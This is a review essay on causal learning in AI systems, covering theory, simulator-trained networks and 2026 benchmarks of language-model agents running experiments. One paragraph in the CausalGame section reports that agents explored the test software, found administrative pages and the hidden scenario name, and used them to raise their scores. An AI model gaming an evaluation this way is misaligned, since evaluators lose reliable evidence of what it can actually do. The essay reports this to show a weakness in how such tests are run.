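Even with this assumption, the transition model doesn't determine how variables within a state affect each other. Suppose a state consists of two lights, X and Y, and pressing a button resets both, with the same probabilities as in the two-variable record. An agent that knows these probabilities can choose perfectly between any goals about the lights that it can pursue by pressing the button. It doesn't need to know whether X switches Y, Y switches X, or a hidden part of the device controls both, because the transition model is the same in all three cases.

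Now suppose an electrician wires X so that it is always on. If X switches Y, Y will come on after 80% of presses. Otherwise, it will come on after 50%. An agent that could reach every goal before the change may now bet wrongly about Y, because the right bet depends on whether X switches Y, which the agent never needed to know.

Richens and colleagues use a more general example, in which one variable affects another at the same moment. Almost every transition model is compatible with either direction of influence. The 2024 theorem shows that coping with a large enough set of changed conditions does require a causal model, so they conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Success at more and more tasks in one software environment is therefore good evidence that an agent can predict the results of its actions there, but much weaker evidence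 that it will cope when someone changes how the software works.

The difference depends on which actions the agent has. If one of its actions held X on, its transition model would include the probability of Y after that action, which would show whether X affects Y. A transition model contains the causal relations that the agent's own actions can distinguish. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge this amounts to in general. They suggest there may be a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities require different levels of causal knowledge. Nayebi proves that even a perfect transition model is not, in general, enough to answer counterfactual questions.

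## Can a system trained on passive data learn to use interventions?

A system can get interventional data by acting during training, while its weights are still changing, or only afterwards, when someone uses it. The causal critique concerns what follows from the data a system has, regardless of when they arrive. A passive learner might therefore learn how to experiment from old records, and then learn about causes by experimenting when it is used.

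In the case of the two-variable record, training on other variables could teach a system to set X, see whether Y changes, and act on the result. The system would still need to run that test, because training on other variables cannot establish whether X causes Y.

### Agents that act in training and in use

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that could act both during and after training. Meta-reinforcement learning rewards a network across many tasks so that it learns a procedure for handling new ones. The researchers then freeze the weights, so the agent has to keep what it learns about a new task in its working memory. This is a form of in-context learning, which means using the input to improve without changing the weights.

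Each task had a new causal graph of five variables, one of them hidden. Each variable was the sum of its direct causes, some with a minus sign, plus a little noise. The agent had four steps to gather information. The program then set a visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which one it was. The agent picked a visible variable and received that variable's value as its reward. If the program set X, and Y depended only on X with a minus sign, Y would be about 5 and a good choice. On average, picking at random scored −1.25, and merely avoiding the variable at −5 scored 0.

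| Condition | What the agent saw first | What it had to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Cases in which a variable of its choice happened to be 5 | Which variable is highest when the program sets one to −5 |
| Interventional | Cases in which it had set a variable to 5 | The same |
| Counterfactual | Cases in which it had set a variable to 5 | Which variable would have been highest in the last case if the program had set one to −5 instead |

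In the observational condition, the agent earned more reward than a calculation that used every correlation exactly but treated setting a variable to −5 the same as seeing it at −5. The agent had this advantage only when the variable had a direct cause, because only then do seeing and setting give different answers. The advantage also held on 408 graphs that had not appeared in training, either in their original form or with their variables relabelled.

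This is not a counterexample to the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent's rewards in training depended on what happened when the program set variables. The agent had therefore received interventional feedback about a huge number of other graphs. Every arrow also ran from an earlier variable in a fixed list to a later one. The agent could have learned this rule in training, and then it would never have to work out an arrow's direction.

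Hidden common causes would still be a problem for such an agent. Agents that could intervene by setting variables did only marginally better overall than agents that could only observe (p = 0.06), but they did clearly better when the variable in question shared a hidden cause with another (p = 10⁻⁵). They also earned more when they chose their own interventions than when the program chose at random, so they had learned something about which interventions are useful.

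In the counterfactual condition, the program reused the noise from the last case when it calculated the reward. Agents trained this way did better than the interventional agents only when several variables would have tied without the noise, so the noise determined which was highest. Only a simulator can provide this training, because nobody can rerun a real case with the same noise.

### Copying an expert who experiments

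In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained systems without letting them act during training. They point out that passive data need not be observational, since the data in a scientific paper are experimental even for someone who only reads it.

In their formal argument, an expert faces many systems with different causal graphs. In each one, the expert first sets every variable in turn and sees what changes. The expert then receives a goal and uses the results to choose the best action. A learner can easily imitate the first phase because the list of actions is the same every time. Repeating those actions on a new system gives the learner the information it needs to work out the new graph. In principle, it can then choose the right action for its goal, although a real network might fail to interpret results it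 has never seen before.

This setting avoids the self-delusion in the prize-and-frog example because the learner can also see the experimental results that the expert relies on.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in each episode. The agent had five steps to experiment and then had to make one variable as high as possible. In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the tests, the best way to raise E was to set D or a variable that acted through D. An agent that had only memorised which variables matter for E would have ignored D.

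The imitation-trained agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best action more closely than several simpler rules did, such as repeating the experiment that had produced the highest value of E or picking the variable most correlated with E. In a version with ten variables, the agent received a list of the five that mattered and experimented on exactly those, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

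The agents needed to experiment when in use. They did much worse when the researchers replaced the experiments with plain observation in both training and testing. They also needed varied training data. The original records covered 1,277 graph shapes. Agents trained on 428 shapes coped less well with new graphs, and those trained on 195 did poorly. So a passive learner can acquire a general method of experimenting, but it may need demonstrations on many different systems.

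### Explanations and language models

A second task used objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which feature. It can experiment by changing a feature of one object and then picking an object up. Agents that imitated an expert learned this task from images. They learned it much better when they were also trained to predict sentences explaining the result of each experiment.

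Explanations had a more striking effect in a version of the task without experiments. In the training records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape mostly chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about colour or texture chose by those features instead.

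Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations may supply the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl demanded. This seems right, but it also means that the agents learned which feature mattered from the explanations instead of discovering it themselves. A false explanation would presumably have misled them just as effectively. Cartwright's adage still holds here, because the explanations gave the agents causal information in words.

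The researchers also gave a text version of the task with experiments to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever earned a reward. The model then had to play a game in which the third feature did. It could do this if the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not reliably without them.

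The details of the prompt make this result less impressive. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so the model had seen experiments on the third feature, although they had always failed. In another version, the expert stopped after finding the right feature. If texture was the missing feature, the examples contained no experiments on it, and the model's performance on texture dropped sharply. The model could follow a demonstrated plan and interpret a success it had not seen, but it was much worse at adding an experiment to the plan. Chinchilla is also an old model, and Lampinen and colleagues expected models with some active training to do better.

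All these agents are compatible with the theorem behind the causal critique, because their training data included the results of experiments and they ran further experiments on each new system. Internet text also contains many such results, from clinical trials to accounts of people fixing software. Training a language model only on text therefore doesn't prove that it has only observational data.

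### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Once trained, some networks can answer causal questions without acting at all. Researchers train them on examples from a simulator that generates random causal models, so the correct answer to each example is known.

*Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to infer causal graphs from data. According to *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024), a program draws a random graph, generates a dataset from it, and trains the network to output the graph when given the dataset. After many such examples, the network can give probabilities for the arrows in a new dataset's causal graph without further training. Ke and colleagues report that the network also worked on datasets unlike those it was trained on.

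Prior-data fitted networks apply the same idea to the effects of interventions. The "prior" is the range of causal models that the simulator can produce and how often it produces each. In each round of training in *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the simulator draws a structural causal model and generates a table of observational data from it. The simulator then intervenes on the same model, setting a treatment to 0 or 1, and records the outcome. The network receives the table, the features of a new case and the value of the treatment, and it learns to predict the outcome. Training repeats these steps for millions of models. After training, the network receives only a table of observational data and a question about an intervention.

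On more than 1,000 simulated datasets, Do-PFN did about as well as methods that were given the true causal graph. This was possible because the network, though it never acted itself, was trained on the results of interventions that the researchers performed inside the simulator.

In the two-variable example, the network's prediction depends on how often the simulator produces each mechanism, because the record fits all three equally well. If the simulator produces them equally often, the best prediction the network can learn for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the average of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.6. If the simulator makes X cause Y in 80% of models and uses each of the other mechanisms in 10%, the best prediction is 0.74. A longer record would change neither figure, and neither is correct under any of the mechanisms.

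Robertson and colleagues prove that their training method minimises the difference between the network's predictions and the true results of interventions, averaged over models from the simulator. They state that this proof does not mean every causal effect can be estimated.

Other networks build in narrower assumptions. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network called CausalPFN learned from simulated cases in which treatment depended only on recorded features and chance. Its estimates are valid only for data of that kind, which the adjustment formula for the drug records also requires. In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Ma and Frauen (2025) also build simulators for other situations, including one in which researchers have an instrument,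 something that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. A user still has to know which situation applies.

A good network of this type should at least show when the data cannot settle a question. Do-PFN outputs a whole distribution of outcomes, so *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) goes too far when it claims that existing networks cannot do this because they give a single estimate with no indication of whether to trust it. Robertson and colleagues found that Do-PFN's uncertainty reflected when the data could not identify an effect, though it was slightly too cautious when they could. But a predicted distribution can still hide the problem. For a yes-or-no outcome, a prediction of 0.6 looks the same whether the network has narrowed the effect to 0.6 or is averaging three possible values of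 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5.

Danisman and colleagues conclude that these networks "do not solve causal inference". Two equally powerful networks can favour different graphs from the same Markov equivalence class, so the researchers recommend judging networks by how well they express uncertainty.

The researchers' own method trains networks on simulated individuals, each with an outcome under treatment and an outcome without it. No real dataset contains such pairs, and even a randomised trial does not reveal how the two outcomes are correlated. In a test on real twins, the researchers treated each pair as one individual under two conditions and predicted one twin's outcome from the other's. Their method reduced the squared error by 22–48% compared with networks that used a correlation picked at random from the values the data allowed. The improvement suggests that the simulated individuals resembled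 twins in this respect, but the method would learn the wrong correlation from a less suitable simulator.

### A claim that language models need an interventional loop

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that fine-tuning and in-context learning cannot teach a model to distinguish causal graphs that produce similar data. They propose using a loop of questions about interventions instead. If they are right, passive training has a limit that the experiments above did not reveal.

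Each problem in the Corr2Cause benchmark describes in words which variables are correlated and which are independent, then makes a claim such as "A is a cause of C". The right answer is yes only if the claim is true in every causal graph that fits the description.

Their impossibility theorem treats a trained model as a kernel predictor. Such a predictor represents each input as a list of features and scores it with a weighted sum. The kernel measures how similar two representations are. If two inputs have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, the theorem states that

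difference between their scores ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights and κ limits the length of a representation. Two nearly identical inputs must therefore get nearly identical scores. (The proof also needs the two representations to be equally long. If one is twice as long as the other but points in the same direction, δ can be 0 and the scores can still differ.)

The theorem assumes that training leaves the kernel almost unchanged. Real networks can learn new features and come to represent similar inputs very differently. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that leaving the fixed-kernel regime might remove the obstacle, so they have not shown that fine-tuning must fail.

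Even with a fixed kernel, the obstacle grows slowly as variables are added. They estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² for graphs with d variables. The weights needed for a given difference in scores would then grow in proportion to d, so a model would need weights only four times as large for 24 variables as for 6. Fine-tuned models already score between 92 and 98 out of 100 on the original benchmark, which has up to 6 variables. Those scores may overstate the models' understanding, since performance collapses when the variables are renamed, but that failure is different from being unable to separate the graphs.

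The paper's main example, which compares the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ with the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, has a more basic problem. These graphs are Markov equivalent, like the graphs of smoking, tar and cancer, but Roy and Parbhoo say that they are not, and that the description contains the information needed to distinguish them. They also call the graphs observationally equivalent in a caption and say in the text that their descriptions are identical. No method can use identical descriptions to distinguish the graphs, whatever its kernel. The benchmark doesn't require a method to distinguish them either, because the same description and claim have the same right answer whichever graph produced them.

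In the proposed solution, a language model with frozen weights reads the description and suggests up to eight candidate graphs. A separate program finds a question to which the candidates imply different answers, such as whether V₃ would change if someone set V₁. The language model answers the question three times, and the majority answer counts. The program then multiplies the probability of each candidate consistent with that answer by 0.9 and the probability of each other candidate by 0.1, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

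Nobody ever sets V₁. The answer comes from the same model reading the same description, so it contains no new data about the system. If the chain and the fork are equally likely, any way of answering from the description is correct half the time. But the program treats each answer as the result of a new experiment that is correct 90% of the time. After three yes answers, the program calculates odds of 729 to 1 for the chain, although the evidence still favours neither graph.

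Roy and Parbhoo reply that if the model reports the effects of interventions reliably, its answers have the same logical content as a physical experiment. That is true, but it leaves the reliability unexplained. A model might know from its training text that smoking leads to cancer, but it has no such source of knowledge about variables called A and B.

Their guarantee for the loop fails even if the model's answers are reliable. With eight candidate graphs and answers that are right 99% of the time, their formula gives a success rate of at least 92% after one round. But one yes-or-no answer can identify the right graph among eight equally likely ones at most 25% of the time. The proof wrongly treats every question as separating the true graph from all the others at once.

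The loop raised the best model's score on the original benchmark from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100, and a much smaller model's from 26.8 to 72.6. The gains probably come from better reasoning about the description, since the loop makes the model write out candidate graphs and check them piece by piece. To show that the questions about interventions matter, the researchers would have to compare the loop with one that asks equally simple questions about correlations.

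Roy and Parbhoo's larger benchmark, with 7 to 24 variables, provides little evidence because the right answer to every test problem is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%. The best version of the loop averages 86.0% in one of the paper's tables and 83.2% in another. A fine-tuned model's score falls from 69.7% on the smallest graphs to 35.1% on the largest, which they attribute to the kernel obstacle. But the share of yes answers in the full dataset rises from 16% at 7 variables to 46% at 24. A model that guessed yes at those rates would drop from 84% to 54% on the test, so some of the decline may come from the mismatch between training and test data.

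The loop would be sound if the program got its answers from a real system. It could then set V₁ and check whether V₃ changed, as agents do in benchmarks that let them choose their own experiments. Each result would, on average, favour the true graph.

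## How well do language model agents run their own experiments?

In 2026, several groups built hidden systems that respond to an agent's experiments and tested language model agents on them. The researchers know each system's causal graph, so they can check an agent's conclusions and how it reached them. The agent has to predict a measurement in CausaLab, draw the causal graph in the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark (ACDB), repair a failing production system in ACED, and design a drone in CausalGame.

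### Right predictions from a third of the graph

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, set their task in an imaginary laboratory. A crystal has properties such as temperature and conductivity, which affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency through equations that the program draws afresh for each episode. The agent sees records of earlier crystals and can adjust one crystal, one property at a time. It then has to predict the frequency of another crystal, whose other properties it can see, and write down the causal graph. In the standard version, a system of k variables comes with two records and 4(k − 1) adjustments. (An adjustment shifts a property's baseline without removing the influence of its causes, so it is weaker than do(X = x), but it still shows what the property affects.)

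The graph gets an edge score, F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's arrows that are right) with recall (the share of the true arrows that it lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The project page *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law* describes a case in which a model predicted well but got the causal graph wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a high reasoning setting, received 20 records of a six-variable system and could not adjust any of the variables. It predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly, but its score for the graph's edges was only 0.47.

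Every arrow the model listed was right (precision 1.00), but it left out about two thirds of the true arrows (recall 0.32), so its answer is better described as incomplete than wrong. It found all the arrows into frequency, with the right weights. Its recall was the same with 5, 10 or 20 records, which suggests that it reported only the direct causes of frequency.

Those causes are enough to predict frequency, because it is a weighted sum of properties the agent can see, but not to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose frequency is 20 plus twice the temperature plus the conductivity. If each extra degree also raises conductivity by 3, heating the crystal by one degree raises its frequency by 5. An agent that doesn't know temperature affects conductivity would expect an increase of 2.

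The model may have been right to leave out the other arrows, because observation often cannot determine their direction and the answer format cannot record a connection of unknown direction. When the model had five records and could make up to 20 adjustments, its edge score rose to 0.80, and 80% of its predictions were correct. The low score therefore seems to reflect the limits of observational data more than a failure of reasoning, and the model's own experiments supplied much of the missing information.

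Other edge scores are harder to interpret. With adjustments but no records, the same model predicted 98–100% of frequencies in four-variable systems, but scored between 0.22 and 0.32 for the graph and about the same for the arrows into frequency. It could hardly have made those predictions with the wrong equation, so many runs may have failed to write down the right one.

Performance falls as the systems gain variables. On the standard budget, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops from 100% with three variables to 64% with seven, and its edge score drops from 1.00 to 0.75. The smaller GPT-5-mini's accuracy drops from 90% to 16%. GPT-5-mini can also find the right arrows without finding the right equation. When the researchers replaced linear equations with quadratic ones in four-variable systems, its accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, but its edge score fell only from 0.79 to 0.74.

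### Agents and classical algorithms

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares agents with a classical algorithm on the same 48 systems. Each system has four to seven variables, linear equations and no hidden common causes. The agent gets between 15 and 50 observations and can set one variable at a time, which yields another 10 to 25 samples. It is allowed the smallest number of interventions that could determine the causal graph, plus at most two.

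The classical algorithm, PC, tests which variables are independent and draws the arrows that follow from the results. The researchers added a simple rule for experiments, which sets the variable with the most undirected connections to a high value and draws an arrow from it to any neighbour on those connections whose average changes. The table gives the edge score out of 100, counting only arrows with the right direction.

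| Method | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, with the simple rule for interventions | 13.6 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| Random graphs | 23.6 | – |

PC scores badly on observational data because it leaves an arrow undirected when the data don't determine its direction, and undirected arrows score nothing. Interventions triple its score, but they don't help either language model. GPT-5.4 does no better than a program that draws graphs at random.

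With interventions, the models also drew many more false arrows than the PC algorithm, without finding more true ones. Of the arrows PC drew, 67% were right, compared with 35% of Sonnet's and 36% of GPT-5.4's. PC found 33% of the true arrows, Sonnet 30% and GPT-5.4 19%.

This comparison favours PC in some ways. The systems satisfy PC's assumptions by design, and every direct effect is strong enough for the simple rule to detect. The models had to read tables of raw numbers and could not run code, so they could not have used PC. Sonnet did better than PC at the two levels with the fewest samples, scoring 31.9 to PC's 15.2 on the harder one. Deb and colleagues call their results a calibration report, partly because random graphs score so well.

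*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a less tidy problem. In its repair task, the output of a greenhouse, data centre or similar system has dropped, and the agent has to restore it and explain the fault. The agent has about 25 controls, 26 measurable signals and 15 experiments, and it can run code. Each experiment either records 400 units as they are or sets any combination of controls on 400 new units. The controls and signals have realistic names, but the benchmark assigns their causal roles at random, so the agent can't rely on background knowledge. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

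GPT-6 Astra repaired 53% of the 54 systems in the main test, averaged over three runs, and both repaired and explained 43%. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired and explained 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) stayed below 4%.

A simple script did about as well as Astra at repairs. It ranks the controls by their correlation with output in one batch of data, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best setting. On the full set of 540 systems, it repaired 52.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 36.5%. Procedures that first learned a causal graph repaired up to 45%. The researchers designed the systems so that picking a repair from correlations alone would fail, but the script uses correlations only to decide which controls to test.

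The script has an advantage because it keeps all its data in memory. An agent sees only its latest result and its own notes, unless it runs code on the earlier data. When the ACED researchers gave Astra its full history, its repair rate on the same systems rose from 50% to 65% (p = 0.02), well above the script's. The classical procedures were also poor at explaining faults. They never repaired a system with two independent causes, or one where a treatment helps some units and harms others. No agent repaired more than 6% of either kind.

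### Choosing what to test

The ACED researchers know what every possible repair would achieve, so they can trace how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of each model's investigations that reached each point, based on one run per model. A "real cause" is a control that acts on the fault itself.

| Model | Tested a real cause by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Repaired and explained |
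|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Nearly half of all investigations never tested a real cause by itself. The GPT-6 models usually did, but about half of their investigations never tried a working repair, most often because they lacked a second control or the right setting. When agents did try a working repair, they recommended it 95% of the time, so most repair failures came from deciding what to try. Some of this is ordinary search, like finding the best dose of a known treatment, which takes trials but little causal insight.

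A companion test shows how much easier the work is when someone else specifies what to compare. Models answer causal questions about other hidden systems, such as which treatment helps patients without harming a protected group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never completed a repair, answered 90% correctly with its best setup. It got 58% right on a similar set of questions when guessing without any data. A classical procedure aimed at the question got 96% right.

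In CausaLab's four-variable systems, GPT-5.2 also chose experiments that left an average of 3.6 causal graphs possible, even though it could make 12 adjustments. Three well-chosen experiments are enough to identify any graph of that size if the experimenter can set any variable. Choosing each experiment by its expected information gain would presumably have left fewer possible graphs.

However, Yang and colleagues argue that an agent learns something from choosing its own experiments that it cannot learn from someone else's. They compared letting GPT-5-mini choose its own interventions with giving it the results of a series selected to leave few possible causal graphs.

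| System | Experiments | Correct predictions | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables | Self-chosen | 48% | 0.79 |
| Four variables | Supplied | 90% | 0.73 |
| Six variables | Self-chosen | 24% | 0.63 |
| Six variables | Supplied | 44% | 0.57 |

The supplied experiments greatly improved the model's predictions, so it had been missing useful data when it chose its own. The argument for letting it choose rests on a difference of about 0.06 in edge scores, from 50 episodes per condition with one small model. A fairer test would give one agent the exact experiments that another had chosen, because the two conditions here contained different experiments. An intervention's results contain the same information whoever chose it, so any remaining difference would come from how the model uses them, perhaps because choosing an experiment makes it state what it expects to see.

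### Reading the results

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the data themselves are misleading. An agent must divide protection among seven parts of a drone so that as many drones as possible survive their missions. It can test designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches, and the program then flies its final design 1,000 times.

The agent can inspect only the drones that come back. In one family of scenarios, bad weather damages antennas, and a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so most drones that return have damaged antennas. Protecting the antennas would keep them transmitting and get more drones shot down, but an agent might conclude from the damage that they need more protection. In another family, a hidden source of interference affects both a drone's altitude and its chance of failure.

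None of the 30 models came close to the best possible survival rate of 78–85%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 68.0%. Giving every part the same high protection achieved 52.7%, and letting a model analyse ten randomly chosen deployments achieved 57.5% on average. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% normally and 65.4% with its largest reasoning budget. Removing the selection effect raised survival across the models from 63.8% to 72.5%, so misleading data explain a good part of the shortfall.

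Three language models graded the agents' reports and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. Their grades for causal reasoning agreed only moderately, but they rarely found a correct account of the mechanism, even in reports on successful designs.

CausalGame also examines the designs that agents tried in 504 sessions with the antenna scenarios. In 74% of sessions, the agent tried at most two values for at least one part, which is a failure of exploration only if that part mattered. In 10%, the agent found a suitably weak antenna but then submitted a strong one. For example, one session with Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with antenna protection of 5 but finally chose 10.

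Chance may account for some of this drift. If an agent divides its 200 drones into ten batches of 20, the standard error of each batch's survival rate is about ten percentage points. About one time in five, a design that saves 70% of drones will then look worse than one that saves 60%. The researchers calculated the best possible rate from the true equations, which no agent could recover exactly from 200 drones.

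Some agents experimented on the simulator instead of the drones. When they had tools for exploring the software, they found administrative pages and the hidden name of the scenario, which could reveal the trap. Knowing the name raised survival by 18.5 percentage points on average. The researchers closed this leak before collecting their main results, but it shows that an agent's success in an interactive test may not come from understanding the causal system being tested.

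ACDB gives clearer evidence that agents have trouble interpreting results, because its interventions are reliable and its data contain no selection effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower with interventions than without at five of the six difficulty levels. The drop is not statistically significant at the two levels where Deb and colleagues tested it, but the interventional data tripled PC's score, so they should have helped the model too. Deb and colleagues suggest that the model may have revised arrows it had already got right.

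In ACED's question-answering test, agents sometimes found strong evidence for the right answer but still failed to give it. This happened in 35% of failed investigations when ACED removed the limit on turns. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with a human on 85% of a sample.

### Stopping too soon

GPT-5-mini left about half of its adjustments unused in CausaLab's four- and five-variable systems. It did so whether it succeeded or failed, so stopping early does not by itself explain the failures. Allowing more adjustments did not help much either. In four-variable systems with three records, its accuracy was 62% with up to three adjustments and 58% with up to 24.

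It matters more whether the agent's final hypothesis fits the data it has collected. According to the CausaLab project page, the final hypotheses in successful runs matched the agent's data 90.8% of the time, compared with 45.6% in failed runs. Many failed runs therefore ended with a hypothesis that the agent could have rejected without another experiment.

Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checks its hypothesis against its data before it answers. Accuracy in four-variable systems rose from 48% to 60%. On 50 systems this would be six more successes, which could be due to chance. Still, the check takes little extra work and addresses an error that is directly visible in the records.

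The number of experiments did matter for a stronger model on a harder task. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired and explained 17% of ACED's systems with 15 experiments and 30% with 30 (p = 0.04). With eight experiments, its repair rate fell from 39% to 26%.

Agents can also stop experimenting too soon. When Deb and colleagues gave their models tools for calculating correlations and testing independence, the models ran more tests, intervened less and drew fewer arrows. Sonnet's edge score fell from 31.7 to 28.0 and GPT-5.4's from 22.9 to 18.8. Both still got a perfect efficiency score, because the benchmark's measure penalises only unnecessary interventions.

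### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests experimentation without mentioning causes or graphs. An agent enters an unfamiliar game and must discover its rules by acting. People can solve all the games. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the foundation's rescored results. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

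Astra's score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Much of its difficulty on the standard harness may therefore have been keeping track of what it had learned. That would fit with the fact that its repairs improved when it could see its full history.

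These scores are strong evidence that language model agents can learn from their own actions. An agent that wins unfamiliar games must have learned what its actions do, at least where winning depends on it. But it has learned a transition model, which doesn't necessarily show how the parts of a game affect one another, as in the example of the two lights.

The games also don't test whether an agent can recognise misleading records. The agent's data come from its own moves, so it doesn't have to work out why someone else acted as they did. Astra had much more trouble with ACED, where some of the records are confounded or filtered.

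### Should the agent supply the conclusions?

Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that language models should assist causal discovery but never supply its conclusions. An agent may summarise the data, explain what each algorithm assumes, run the one the user chooses and help interpret the output. It should not add arrows to the causal graph, choose their directions or set constraints on the graph. The researchers built an online platform, causal-learn+, on this principle.

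Zheng and colleagues worry about losing track of where a conclusion came from. Suppose an analysis of medical records produces a causal graph with an arrow from smoking to tar in the lungs. If an algorithm derived the arrow from the data and stated assumptions, a reader can check both. If a language model added it, the arrow may reflect something the model read, the wording of the prompt or an invention, and the graph looks the same in every case. Small decisions, such as dropping a variable or adjusting a threshold until an expected factor appears, can also obscure the source of a conclusion. Zheng and colleagues therefore want users to approve each of these openly.

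The ACDB results support some of this caution, since PC's arrows were right about twice as often as the models'. Roy and Parbhoo's loop is an example of what can go wrong, because it treats a language model's answers about interventions as experimental results.

But the principle is most convincing when nobody can run an experiment, which is the situation Zheng and colleagues mainly have in mind. When an agent can experiment, it matters less where a hypothesis came from, because the experiment can refute it. In ACED, the classical procedures were worse than the best agents at explaining faults, so barring language models from proposing hypotheses would sacrifice some of that ability. A compromise would let the agent propose graphs and experiments while a separate program checks each graph against all the data so far. Many of the failed runs in CausaLab would not have passed that check.

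## Are language models causal learners or stores of human knowledge?

When a language model agent adds an arrow to a causal graph, it may be repeating something it read. According to one influential view, language models in general pass on what people have found out, whereas children discover new causal facts by acting. The view's best-known proponent is Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley.

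*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) calls AI models cultural technologies, tools that help people learn from other people, as writing and libraries do. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares them to markets and bureaucracies, and concludes that we should not think of them primarily as intelligent agents. The statistician Shalizi, who co-wrote that article, describes language models as a new form of information retrieval (2025). In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and the political scientist Henry Farrell call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

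The strongest argument for this view is that knowing many causal facts is different from being able to discover one. A library may contain every causal fact that anyone has written down, but discovering a new one requires trying something, comparing the result with what was expected, and changing one's mind. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* gives the example of a world in which only birds can fly, and claims that a language model trained on that world's text would never come up with an aeroplane.

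This differs from the causal critique, which concerns what a learner can conclude from observational data. Gopnik and her colleagues can accept that a model's training text includes the results of real experiments, because their point is that other people did those experiments.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people and models to find new uses for everyday objects. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People usually associate a compass with a ruler, but the teapot works. Children aged three to seven chose the right object 85% of the time, and adults 95% of the time. Five language models scored between 8% and 75%.

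The models did better, and came closer to people, at saying which familiar objects go together than at finding a new use for one. On the first task, they scored between 59% and 83%, compared with 88% for children and 84% for adults.

However, the best model score was five percentage points below the children's for matching and ten points below for new uses. Most of the evidence for a special weakness in finding new uses therefore comes from the weaker models, and all five models date from 2023 or earlier. The children did not try out the objects either. They chose the teapot because they already knew its shape, so the test shows that they could apply old knowledge in a new way, but not that they discovered anything by acting.

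### The blicket detector

A better test of discovery is the blicket detector, a machine that Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets look no different from the other objects, so the only way to identify them is to see what makes the machine light up.

The machine follows one of two rules. Under the disjunctive rule, any one blicket turns on the light. Under the conjunctive rule, the light turns on only when all the blickets (two in most studies) are on the machine together. The causal graph is the same under both rules, with an arrow from each blicket to the light, so a learner has to find out how the causes combine as well as which objects are causes.

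With four objects, there are 15 possible sets of blickets and two rules. These give 30 combinations but only 26 different machines, because the two rules are equivalent when there is only one blicket. Suppose a learner tries each object by itself. If two of them light up the machine, she has identified it. If none does, she knows that the rule is conjunctive, but 11 sets of blickets are still possible. Starting with two objects together is better, because 13 of the 26 machines would light up, so either result eliminates half of them.

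In earlier experiments, four-year-olds who saw evidence that a machine followed a conjunctive rule applied that rule to new objects. Adults tended to fall back on the disjunctive rule. Gopnik and her colleagues attribute this to children's weaker expectations about how causes usually work.

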